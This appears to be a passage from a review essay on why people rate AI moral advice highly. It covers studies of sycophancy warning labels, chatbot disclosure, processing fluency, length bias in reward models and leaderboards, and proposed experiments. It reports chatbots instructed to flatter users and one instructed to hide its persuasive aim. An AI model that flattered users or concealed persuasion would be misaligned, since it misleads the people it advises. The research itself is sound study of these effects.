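A label can also warn about a system's behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (June 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which they had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third gave the same warning and added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

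The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no label, in standardised units (d), with 95% intervals for the last two rows. The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest. If answers on a seven-point scale have a typical spread of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.15 is less than a quarter of a point.

| Outcome | Plain AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
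|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not reliable | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not reliable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not reliable | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

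The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly but did not reliably make people less sure they were right or more willing to make amends. However, the paper's title claims more than these figures support. The researchers planned to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect only if the interval excluded an improvement of 0.15. Of the four comparisons between a flattery warning and no label, only the one testing the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends meets this standard. The estimated effects on people's belief that they were right (−0.08 and −0.09) are also close to the fall in trust in performance (−0.11), which was significant.

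Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the results can't show how much the flattery influenced people, and therefore how much influence there was for a warning to remove. An earlier study in *Science* had found that flattering AI makes people less willing to repair a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues also relied on what people said they should do and did not check whether anyone apologised.

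### Why ratings and conduct come apart

Participants in Maier and colleagues' study rated GPT-5.5 far above human advisers but gave no more of a possible £97 prize to charity after talking to it. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differances was reliable. The study did not test labels, because the researchers told everyone truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a person. GPT-5.5's higher ratings probably did not lead to larger donations because it recommended similar amounts to the human advisers. When advisers suggested a sum, GPT-5.5 suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90.

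People may also follow advice because it suits them. In the die-roll experiment, advice to lie increased lying but advice to be honest didn't reduce it, even though people without advice were already over-reporting their rolls by nearly half a point on average. Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to lie gives people an excuse. Among people told the source of their advice, those advised to lie found lying more justifiable than those advised to be honest (41 against 28 out of 100). Those advised to lie also shifted about as much responsibility to an AI adviser as to a human one, so a source can supply an excuse even if people don't respect it. Flattery may work in a similar way, since the user has a motive to believe it.

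In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice also moved people more than generous advice did, by 22 points compared with 15. But people in their later experiment started out well on the generous side of the scale. If people in the second experiment did too, selfish advice had more room to move them.

Evidence from moral dilemmas is against another possible explanation, that good reasons persuade people whoever states them. In a third experiment, with 663 people, Landes and colleagues had the chatbot recommend the selfish option with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selfishness, and adding good reasons did not reliably increase the effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. The trolley follow-up also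 found that advice without an argument worked as well as advice with one. People seem to accept a recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong. Reasons may matter more on factual questions, since Noels and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system lost more than half its persuasive effect when it had to argue without facts or evidence.

Finally, an experiment can miss a small change in conduct. Suppose a warning lowers trust by 0.18 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust changes conduct by 0.3 standard deviations. The warning should then change conduct by 0.18 × 0.3, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need more than 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had about 650. So even if trust does affect what people do, we would expect an experiment of that size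 to detect the fall in trust but not the change in conduct.

### What this means for disclosure rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether such disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies in conversations with 1,500 UK adults. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The results rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

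Participants learned almost nothing new from the label, because 98% to 99% of them in every group knew they had talked to an AI. A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of this disclosure mattered, and they warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it.

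An AI label may be worthwhile because people have a right to know they are talking to a machine, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to protect them from bad advice. The same label appears on good and bad advice, so even if it reduced the influence of AI, it would not help people tell which advice to reject. A label may be more useful on social media posts, where readers often don't know who wrote the text, but the chatbot experiment did not test that. Warnings about the model's behaviour are more informative, but Ibrahim and colleagues worry that a warning that lowers trust without reducing influence could give users a false sense of protection. They recommend changing the model's behaviour as well.

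Disclosing a chatbot's purpose looks more promising, at least when someone is using it to promote a cause. But in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 people using AI shopping assistants, labels modelled on existing online-shopping standards did not seem to help shoppers notice the persuasion. Disclosure also depends on companies describing their instructions honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit. Disclosure may do less against flattery or advice to cheat, where the user already wants to hear what the chatbot says.

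## How easy reading and length can raise a rating

A label works by changing what readers believe about the author, but style can change a rating without any label. The two invented answers about the escaped cat give the same reasons, but the polished one has 48 words and the terse one has 29. A reader might prefer the polished answer because it is easy to read and take that ease as a sign that the advice is right. The reader might also infer from the tidy prose that the author is competent, or from the extra words that the author thought harder and considered more points.

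Psychologists call the feeling that a text is easy to read *processing fluency*. Clear print, common words, simple grammar and repetition can all produce it, and readers often don't notice which one caused it. Polish and length can also raise ratings by changing what readers infer about the author or the answer. These three explanations (ease, inferences about the author and inferences about the answer) lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one feature of a text.

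| Change to the text | If ease raises ratings | If polish suggests competence | If length suggests effort or thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in a clearer font | Rating rises | No change, if readers know the author didn't choose the font | No change |
| Long words in place of short ones | Rating falls | Rating rises, if readers associate long words with ability | Little change |
| A few typing errors that barely slow reading | Little change | Rating falls | No change |
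| Filler that adds no reasons | Rating falls or stays the same | Rating falls or stays the same | Rating rises |
| Readers learn that software tidied and expanded the text | Little change | Advantage shrinks | Advantage shrinks |

The cleanest way to test the effect of easy reading is to use a clearer font, because the words stay the same. Adding filler is a good way to test the effect of length because it gives people more to read, so ease of reading would not predict a higher rating.

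Most of the evidence comes from studies of trivia, admission essays and ordinary questions put to chatbots, so it applies to moral advice only by analogy. A few researchers studied moral judgements, but they asked people how wrong an act was rather than how good a piece of advice was.

### Easy reading and truth

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

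The effect was small (d = 0.13, or about 0.2 points on a typical seven-point scale). It would not explain a large lead for AI advice, but it is bigger than GPT-4's lead over the columnist Appiah in the pilot study (d = 0.08).

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. In one experiment, people judged easier statements to be truer. In another, Unkelbach reversed the effect with a training phase in which easy statements tended to be false. In the last experiment, people learned to associate easily visible colours with falsehood and then applied the lesson to repeated statements, which they would normally have judged truer. Readers who often see chatbots make confident mistakes in smooth prose might learn to distrust smoothness in the same way.

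Recent experiments cast doubt on whether text colour affects how true a statement seems. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied the contrast between text and background in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. A sudden switch from hard to easy text, which some earlier researchers thought would strengthen the effect, made no difference either. After combining their results with published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

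Colour is also very different from prose style. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, tested something closer to it by writing trivia statements in simple and complex versions. In their first two experiments, people took longer to process the complex versions but judged them true just as often. Schmidt and Heck call this surprising because both experiments had enough participants to detect an effect. People may have noticed the awkward grammar and allowed for it, so Schmidt and Heck set out to test this explanation in a third experiment.

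Repetition did affect truth judgements in the same two experiments, and much more evidence supports this effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, of people's tendency to judge statements truer when they meet them again. Repetition makes a statement easier to process but also more familiar, and people may reasonably trust something they think they have heard elsewhere. If this effect carries over to moral text, it could raise ratings of advice full of familiar sentiments, such as the idea that honesty builds trust. It would help a human columnist less if they look for an unusual angle.

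### Long words and the author's intelligence

Many writers seem to believe that difficult prose makes them look clever. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates in which 86.4% admitted having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The belief has some basis, since people with large vocabularies tend to score higher on intelligence tests. A reader may also assume that an author who writes in a complicated way has complicated ideas.

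Oppenheimer tested the strategy on 71 students, using excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English. He made the most complex version by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable entry in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and the moderate version by replacing every third one. Each student read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission). The originals averaged 0.67, the moderate versions −0.17 and the most complex ones −2.1.

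Words taken from a thesaurus can be wrong for the context, so these applicants may have lost marks for misusing them. To address this, Oppenheimer took the wordiest of 25 abstracts from sociology dissertations and replaced its long words with short ones. Among the 85 students who took part, those who read the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, and those who read the original rated it at 4.26.

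In another experiment, 39 students read one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Half knew Descartes had written it, and the rest thought the author was anonymous.

| Author's rated intelligence (1 to 7) | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Attributed to an anonymous author | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The simpler translation raised the rating by about 0.8 points on average, and the name Descartes raised it by about 1.7, roughly twice as much. The more complex translation was also longer, at 98 words against 82, but the extra length evidently didn't make up for the complexity.

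To test the effect of reading ease alone, Oppenheimer gave 51 students the same applicant's essay in either Times New Roman or an italic decorative font. He printed the instructions in the same font as the essay so that students would not blame the applicant for it. Students who read the decorative version rated the applicant's intelligence at 4.04, compared with 4.50 for the plain version. The difference is hard to explain as a judgement about polish, since the wording was identical and the experimenter had chosen the font.

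Easy reading stopped raising ratings when readers could see why a text was hard to read. Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer low on toner, and students who read the faint copy rated the author as *more* intelligent than those who read a clear copy did (5.0 against 4.0). He suggests that they noticed the problem and overcorrected for it. The experiment had only 27 participants.

The paper's statistical evidence is weaker than Oppenheimer suggests when he calls the effect "extremely robust". He reports a significant difference between the three versions of the admission essays, but the published statistic (F = 2.46) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. The statistic for the Descartes translations corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The font result is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Several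 borderline results in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

Complex language also seems to help in some settings. *The predictive utility of word familiarity for online engagements and funding* (2021) covers nearly 1.1 million data points from 12 samples. Common words were associated with better outcomes in social media, academia and entertainment, but complex language was associated with more money for charity campaigns and grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The suggested reason is that people value complexity when they associate effort with worth. These are correlations, so applicants with better projects may have needed more technical words.

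The evidence that impressive but irrelevant vocabulary raises ratings is also weak. Earlier research suggested that people prefer scientific explanations that include irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry terms in an explanation of a biological process. *Three Preregistered Tests of the Reductive Allure Effect* (2025) reports three online experiments that failed to reproduce this, even though some of the materials were identical to the originals.

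These findings make it harder to explain GPT-4's largest lead, which was that readers rated its moral passages as more intelligent than the philosophy students' passages. If GPT-4 used longer or more formal words, Oppenheimer's results suggest that they should have lowered its rating, unless the passages were easy to read for other reasons. Aharoni and colleagues had corrected the grammar in both sets, so grammatical mistakes can't explain the lead. Readers may have responded to GPT-4's tone, organisation, greater length or the reasons it gave.

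### Easy reading and moral wrongness

*Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer* (Laham, Alter and Goodwin, 2009) applied the research on fluency to moral judgement. Participants read about six acts, including a man punching another in a bar, a family eating its dead dog, and a brother and sister kissing passionately (listed in *The Deceptiveness of Sin*, a 2009 blog post quoting the paper). Three of the stories were easy to read and three were hard. Participants judged an act less wrong when its story was unexpectedly easy compared with the ones before it than when it was unexpectedly hard. Laham and colleagues think that easy reading produces a mild good feeling, which softens people's judgement of what they are reading about.

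Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in a paper also titled *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, ran a larger test of this result, with 694 people across five studies, and none of the studies reproduced it. They made text harder to read by changing the background in two studies, the font in two more and the spaces between words in the last. They included breaches of convention as well as moral wrongs. People's emotional reactions to the stories did strongly affect how wrong they judged the acts to be.

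Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022) found the opposite effect in *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*. In three experiments on corporate misconduct, people judged it *less* unethical when the description was hard to read. They argue that difficult text makes people slow down and deliberate, which weakens their first emotional reaction. The effect appeared only among people higher in moral relativism, roughly those who put less weight on universal moral rules. It did not appear when people judged companies' good deeds.

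Grolleau and colleagues base their explanation on earlier research linking hard-to-read fonts with more analytical thinking, but they acknowledge that other psychologists have challenged the original study. They also cite an experiment in which people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas shown in a hard-to-read font. That effect appeared only when participants saw the hard-to-read dilemmas first, so it may depend on the contrast between formats.

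Even if one of these effects is real, it may not raise ratings of well-written advice. Suppose an answer tells the man that hiding the cat's escape would be wrong. The reader should find that verdict slightly less convincing if easy prose makes the act seem less wrong, as Laham and colleagues reported, but more convincing if easy prose makes wrongdoing seem worse, as Grolleau and colleagues reported. Neither group asked whether readers thought the reasoning was better. To find out, researchers would have to show the same moral advice in easy-to-read and hard-to-read formats and ask for separate ratings of the verdict, the reasons and the author.

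### Length, effort and confidence

The quality of an answer is hard to judge, so people may judge something easier instead. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, and Oppenheimer uses it to explain why readers might use ease of reading as a stand-in for the writer's intelligence. Length is another convenient stand-in because readers can see it before they start reading.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of length using questions that had correct answers. They showed people a language model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People probably thought the longer explanations were more thorough, or that the model was more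 likely to be right when it gave a longer explanation. Ease of reading is an unlikely cause, since the longer explanations gave people more to read.

If longer explanations are right more often in everyday life, a reader who can't check the facts has some reason to prefer them, just as people in Unkelbach's experiments had reason to rely on ease when easier statements were more often true. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, however, longer explanations raised people's confidence without being more accurate.

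Moral questions have no answer key, so it is harder to judge how much confidence moral advice deserves. The results from Garcia and colleagues and from the pilot with Appiah's column give no clear sign that length alone makes people rate moral answers more highly.

It also matters whether readers treat length as a sign of effort or of thoroughness. Effort should impress them only if they think the answer took work to write. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they were talking to GPT-5.5 had little reason to admire its effort, but they could still have seen its long replies as thorough. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling some readers that the author spent an hour on the answer and others that it took a few seconds. If readers treat length as a sign of effort, the longer answer should lose much of its advantage in the second group.

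### Length in training and rankings

Human ratings do more than measure language models, because developers also use them for training. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. The developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

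> chance that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose as if each extra 100 words added 0.3 to an answer's score. If two answers are equally good but one is 100 words longer, raters will choose the longer one 57% of the time. This slight preference is easy to overlook in a single comparison, but training can amplify it over many rounds, because adding 100 words is much easier than improving an argument enough to raise the score by the same amount. The model may end up habitually writing long answers, even though no rater asked for them.

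*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), a study of early open models, found something similar. Much of the increase in reward (predicted human approval) during training came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary training, as judged by a language model. The models were small by current standards, so the result matters mainly as history.

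Later training changes more than the length of a model's writing. Anand and colleagues measured how much of each text matched passages in a large collection of writing from before 2023. Human text overlapped most, followed by text from models without the later training, then text from fully trained models. The order was the same for news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts.

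Part of this style can be removed without retraining the model. Anand and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity before and after the later training, then subtracted the difference from the trained model's activity as it wrote. For eight of 11 models, the share of texts that the detector Pangram flagged as AI-written fell by 73 to 98 percentage points, and the texts still appeared relevant and coherent. Two models changed very little. Researchers could use this method to produce moral answers with less of the usual chatbot style, but they would still have to check that the reasons had stayed the same.

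A chatbot can also climb public rankings by writing in a style that people like. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced "style control", which adjusts the ranking for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. They found that length had by far the largest effect, and in 2025 they made the adjusted ranking the default. AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge, also has a ranking corrected for length.

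In simplified form, the correction works like this:

> log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + b × (extra length of A)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing, and *b* is the advantage that comes with extra length, estimated from all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and writes 200 more words, so its log-odds are about 0.41. If *b* is 0.15 per 100 extra words, length accounts for 0.30 of that, which leaves 0.11. A's expected win rate at equal length is therefore about 53%, so most of its lead came with the extra words.

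The correction removes the advantage of length regardless of why voters preferred the longer answers. If they liked the padding, this makes the ranking fairer. But if the longer answers more often contained something useful, the correction also takes away credit they deserved. In an answer to a moral question, an extra sentence might repeat the verdict more warmly, or it might mention a person the shorter answer left out.

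## Attempts to separate style from content in moral answers

A language model's moral answers usually differ from a person's in length, tone, wording and reasons. Researchers can make the two answers equally long before people read them, subtract the effect of length from the ratings afterwards, rewrite an answer so that only its style changes, or vary style and reasoning independently. The last method separates style from reasoning best but takes the most work.

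### Making the answers equally long

Howe and colleagues ran the same survey twice, first with answers at GPT-4's natural length and then with shorter ones. They picked five questions at random from each of ten advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and Appiah's The Ethicist, and always used GPT-4's first answer. About 400 people took part in each survey. Each person read one question with both answers, not knowing who had written them, and said which answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better.

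In the first survey, GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142, so readers could have preferred GPT-4's answers simply because they were longer. For the second survey, the researchers told GPT-4 to answer each question in fewer words than the columnist used, and its average fell to 143. Readers still preferred GPT-4's answers on all five questions.

Howe and colleagues show the size of the preference only in a chart, but their test statistics give a good idea of it. With 400 readers, the share *p* who chose GPT-4 is related to the reported *t* by:

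> t = (p − 0.5) ÷ √(p(1 − p) ÷ 399)

For "better" in the second survey, *t* was 10.2, which gives a share of 73%. The table shows the shares for the other questions, calculated the same way.

| Which answer was... | Share choosing GPT-4, natural length | Share choosing GPT-4, equal length |
|---|---|---|
| More complete | 81% | 77% |
| More balanced | 79% | 75% |
| More helpful | 78% | 74% |
| Better | 77% | 73% |
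| More empathetic | 76% | 69% |

The figures for natural length are probably a couple of points too low, because the analysis of that survey also allowed for differences between dilemmas, which tends to make *t* smaller. Even so, GPT-4 kept most of its lead when its answers were half as long. The largest fall was in empathy, perhaps because reassurance is easy to cut from a short answer. But different people took the two surveys, and a fall of seven points is only slightly more than chance would usually produce.

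Beliefs about the author are unlikely to explain the lead that remained. Readers gave their opinions before learning that a computer had written one of the answers, and when then asked which one, 49% were right, about the same as chance. (Even so, 85% would prefer a person to answer a dilemma of their own.) Wrong guesses can still affect ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians who could not tell GPT-4's newspaper advice from experts' advice gave higher marks for empathy and scientific quality to whatever they thought an expert had written. But when guesses are no better than chance, this bias favours neither source on average.

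Answers of equal length can still differ in style, however. GPT-4 had no instructions about tone, and some of the columnists write partly to entertain. Miss Manners, for instance, is known for her dry wit, which a reader looking for help might count against her. The pilot study by Meincke and colleagues matched tone and format as well as length, and laypeople in that study chose GPT-4 only about 60% of the time. This is what one would expect if aspects of style other than length explain part of GPT-4's lead. But the pilot also used only Appiah's column and asked which answer was more useful, and either of these might have affected the result.

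Answers of equal length can still differ in content. If a columnist uses 40 of 142 words to make a joke and GPT-4 uses them to give another reason, GPT-4's answer has more content. Readers in the second survey found GPT-4's answers more complete even though they were no longer than the columnists', possibly because they did contain more. Matching the answers' length rules out length as an explanation for GPT-4's lead, but it doesn't show whether the lead comes from better reasons or a more pleasing tone.

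### Subtracting the effect of length

If the ratings already exist, a researcher can estimate how much they rise with length and subtract that amount from the machine's lead. Suppose AI answers are 90 words longer than human ones and get ratings 0.6 points higher, and ratings rise by 0.4 points per 100 words (all these figures are invented). Then:

> due to length = 0.4 × 90 ÷ 100 = 0.36
>
> remaining lead = 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24

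The estimate that length accounts for 60% of the lead assumes that the 0.4 points come from the words alone, but longer answers usually contain more reasons too. Suppose 100 extra words typically bring two extra reasons, each reason raises the rating by 0.15 points, and the words themselves add only 0.1. Ratings then rise by 0.1 + (2 × 0.15), or 0.4 points per 100 words, the same slope as in the example.

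If the AI answers follow this pattern, their 90 extra words include an average of 1.8 extra reasons. Those reasons add 0.27 points to the rating, and the extra length alone adds 0.09. Subtracting the full 0.36 points therefore overcorrects for length, because it also removes the benefit of the extra reasons. Subtracting only the 0.09 points due to length would leave a lead of 0.51 points instead of 0.24.

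A researcher could count the reasons in each answer and include the count in the analysis. But someone has to decide where one reason ends and the next begins, and a count gives good and bad reasons the same weight.

The estimate of 0.4 also depends on which answers the researcher compares. Suppose nearly all the AI answers are long and nearly all the human ones are short. A line fitted to both sets would have a slope of about 0.6 points per 90 words, and using that slope to adjust for length would remove the AI's whole lead, even if readers didn't care about length and just preferred the AI's reasons. A safer method is to compare longer and shorter answers from the same source to the same dilemma, if the researcher has enough of them.

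Aharoni and colleagues had only ten pairs of passages, too few to make this kind of adjustment reliably. Dillion and colleagues had 50 dilemmas, but the wording they counted explained only part of GPT-4o's lead.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, by Warren, Nichols and others, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in November 2025 as a reply to Aharoni and colleagues. The title attributes GPT-4's lead to style, but the abstract only summarises the original experiment and gives no method, figures or result to support that claim. Aharoni and Nahmias published a response in the same journal.

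*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites the reply as evidence that specialised language can lead people to see AI systems as morally superior. It also cites the response by Aharoni and Nahmias for the view that persuasive wording affects these impressions more than the quality of reasoning does. These citations don't show how strong the evidence is, or how far the two sides agree. If the reply relies on the same ten pairs, it could show that readers preferred passages with certain features of style, but it would be hard to rule out that they preferred those passages for the reasons they gave.

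The paper that cites them is a survey of 758 people, mostly students in Malaysia, and uses a more elaborate statistical adjustment. Respondents imagined asking a chatbot for moral advice, then rated chatbots on qualities such as likeability, intelligence and morality. People who found chatbots more likeable also tended to rate them as more moral, even after the researchers adjusted for the other qualities (a standardised coefficient of 0.21). The link between intelligence and morality was about as strong (0.20). The researchers call both effects small, and suggest that a good impression of a chatbot in one respect may lead people to view it favourably in others.

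Nobody in the survey read any advice, so the ratings reflect people's general opinions of chatbots. The questionnaire included a statement that chatbots "communicate smoothly and elegantly", which is close to what polish means here, but the researchers dropped it from the analysis because it fitted poorly with the other statements in its group. The paper warns that readers may mistake fluent language for moral competence, but its results provide little evidence about fluency.

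### Rewriting an answer

Researchers can test the effect of style by rewriting an answer, rather than estimating it from answers that also differ in other ways. Kapadia and colleagues did this with financial advice and found that readers preferred the financial planner's style to the AI assistant's. But it is hard to rewrite an answer without changing its content. When Garcia and colleagues had a model shorten its moral justifications to make them look human, the model probably cut some of the reasons too.

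A study of fables happens to allow a similar comparison. For *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) collected 709 fables and short stories with their traditional morals, mainly to test how well language models understand the stories. They also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 write morals for them. Five graduate-level readers rated how well each moral fitted its story, from 1 to 5. Sometimes the three models wrote almost the same moral in different words, and any difference between those ratings ought to come from style.

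In one fable, two roosters fight, and the winner flies onto a roof to crow about his victory, but an eagle catches him. The traditional moral is "Pride goes before destruction." GPT-4o wrote "Pride comes before a fall," Llama wrote "Pride goes before a fall," and Claude wrote "The proud are often brought low." Marcuzzo and colleagues regard all three as correct, and report that readers often preferred more elaborate morals such as Claude's.

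This is weak evidence that people prefer longer answers. Claude's moral is only one word longer than the other two, and the paper gives one example and no statistics for the preference. GPT-4o's morals also had a higher average rating (3.83) than Claude's (3.76), while Llama's averaged 3.66. Readers may have liked Claude's version because it avoids an overused proverb, or because "often" makes it more accurate, since proud people don't always suffer for their pride.

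The researchers suspect that the preference came from how they collected the ratings. They asked readers to judge each moral separately but showed all three on the same screen, and readers seem to have compared them. Someone who sees two equally correct morals side by side may look for any difference that could justify a higher rating. The studies by Howe and Aharoni also showed two answers together, so small differences in style may have mattered more than they would to someone reading a single answer.

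Elaborating an answer can also change its meaning. For a fable whose traditional moral is "Straws show how the wind blows", one model wrote that the way strangers regard you will reflect how those closer to you see you. This fits the story, and such explicit morals sometimes got high ratings, but it loses the general lesson that small signs can reveal larger things. A researcher who expands a terse answer could easily make the same mistake. One safeguard is to ask people who haven't seen the original to list the reasons in each version, and to discard any pair whose lists differ.

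Changing an adviser's style can make it seem more moral without making people follow its advice more often. In a German study of 317 people, *Increased morality through social communication or decision situation worsens the acceptance*, a robot gave advice in either a functional style or a social one, which included talking about itself and saying "we". People rated the social robot as more human and more moral, but they trusted it and followed its recommendations about as much as the functional one. Because the social robot added personal remarks, the two versions differed in content as well as style.

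### Varying the tone and the advice

Researchers who change only the style can't tell whether its effect depends on what the answer says. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied a chatbot's tone, its advice and the severity of the dilemma in an experiment mentioned earlier, which PsyPost described in May 2026. They recruited 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Each person first talked to the chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was either warm, with emojis, or formal and efficient.

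Each person then read a dilemma that either did or did not involve a risk of death. The chatbot gave a prepared answer, which either accepted harm to one person for a greater good or refused to cause harm. People rated how much the chatbot seemed to make deliberate moral choices and to care, and how trustworthy it was.

Tone alone made little difference to how much moral agency or feeling people saw in the chatbot, but its effect depended on the dilemma. When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to find the warm chatbot more caring and trustworthy. When lives were at risk, they credited the formal one with more moral agency and feeling, particularly if it recommended the sacrifice. People also saw slightly more moral feeling in a chatbot that accepted the sacrifice than in one that refused, possibly because they thought it wanted to save as many lives as it could.

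Opposite effects of style can cancel out in an average. Suppose warmth raises trust by 0.3 points in mild dilemmas and lowers it by 0.3 in severe ones. A study with equal numbers of each would show an average effect of zero, and researchers might conclude that tone doesn't matter. Subtracting one fixed amount to correct for style would give the wrong result for both kinds of dilemma.

The experiment still doesn't separate style from the quality of reasoning. The two answers reached different verdicts, and a reader can disagree with a verdict even when the answer argues for it well. Participants had also seen the warm or formal tone in an earlier chat about stress, so the tone may have affected their ratings by shaping their first impression of the chatbot, not as part of the answer. The three factors make eight combinations, with about 56 people in each if the groups were equal, which is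 a small number for showing that tone matters in one combination and not in another.

### Crossing reasoning with style

A better experiment would present strong and weak reasoning for the same verdict, each in both plain and polished prose. Here is an invented example for the man whose sister's cat got out and came home looking fine.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reasoning | Tell her. The cat could be hurt where you can't see, and she'd want to get it checked. | You should tell her. The cat may have an injury that is not yet visible, and she would want to have it examined. |
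| Weak reasoning | Tell her. The cat came home looking fine, so she'd have nothing to worry about when she hears. | You should tell her. The cat returned in apparent good health, and she would therefore have no cause for concern on hearing this. |

The weak answers leave out the possibility of a hidden injury, and they explain why telling her would be easy but not why she needs to know. Both plain answers have 18 words and both polished ones have 23, so length can't make the strong reasoning look better. Length still differs between the plain and polished styles, but a larger experiment could vary it separately.

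The weak answers should have realistic flaws. Absurd reasons like those Landes and colleagues used would be too easy to reject, and a real adviser is more likely to overlook something, as GPT-4 did in its answer about the trust fund. Philosophers who don't know the purpose of the experiment could check that the strong answers are better and that polishing hasn't changed the reasons.

Each reader would see only one version of each answer, with a randomly chosen label that says a human wrote it, says an AI wrote it, or is missing. After giving all the ratings, readers would say who they thought had written each answer. Suppose the average ratings out of seven, taking the labels together, came out like this:

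| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasoning | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Weak reasoning | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Gain from strong reasoning | 0.8 | 0.5 | |

On average, strong reasoning raises ratings by 0.65 points and polish raises them by 0.55. Polish helps weak answers more than strong ones, so readers are worse at telling good reasoning from bad when both are well written. These readers rate the plain strong answer (5.0) almost the same as the polished weak one (4.9). If polish had a slightly larger effect, they would prefer the worse reasoning.

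Detecting that last pattern takes many readers. If each person rated one answer and ratings had a typical spread of 1.5 points, researchers would need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.3 points from polish. They would need about 3,100 to detect a 0.3-point difference between the two gains from polish, as in the table. Having each person rate several answers would reduce these numbers. Researchers would also need many dilemmas, because with only a few, the result could depend on how they happened to write those answers.

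Several experiments have covered parts of this design. One, *Justification optional*, appears to be another version of the trolley follow-up described earlier. Its 1,269 participants accepted advice about as readily without an argument as with one, whether the researchers attributed the advice to a chatbot or to a moral adviser.

| Experiment | Reasoning | Style | Source label |
|---|---|---|---|
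| *Justification optional* | An argument or none | Not varied | Chatbot or moral adviser |
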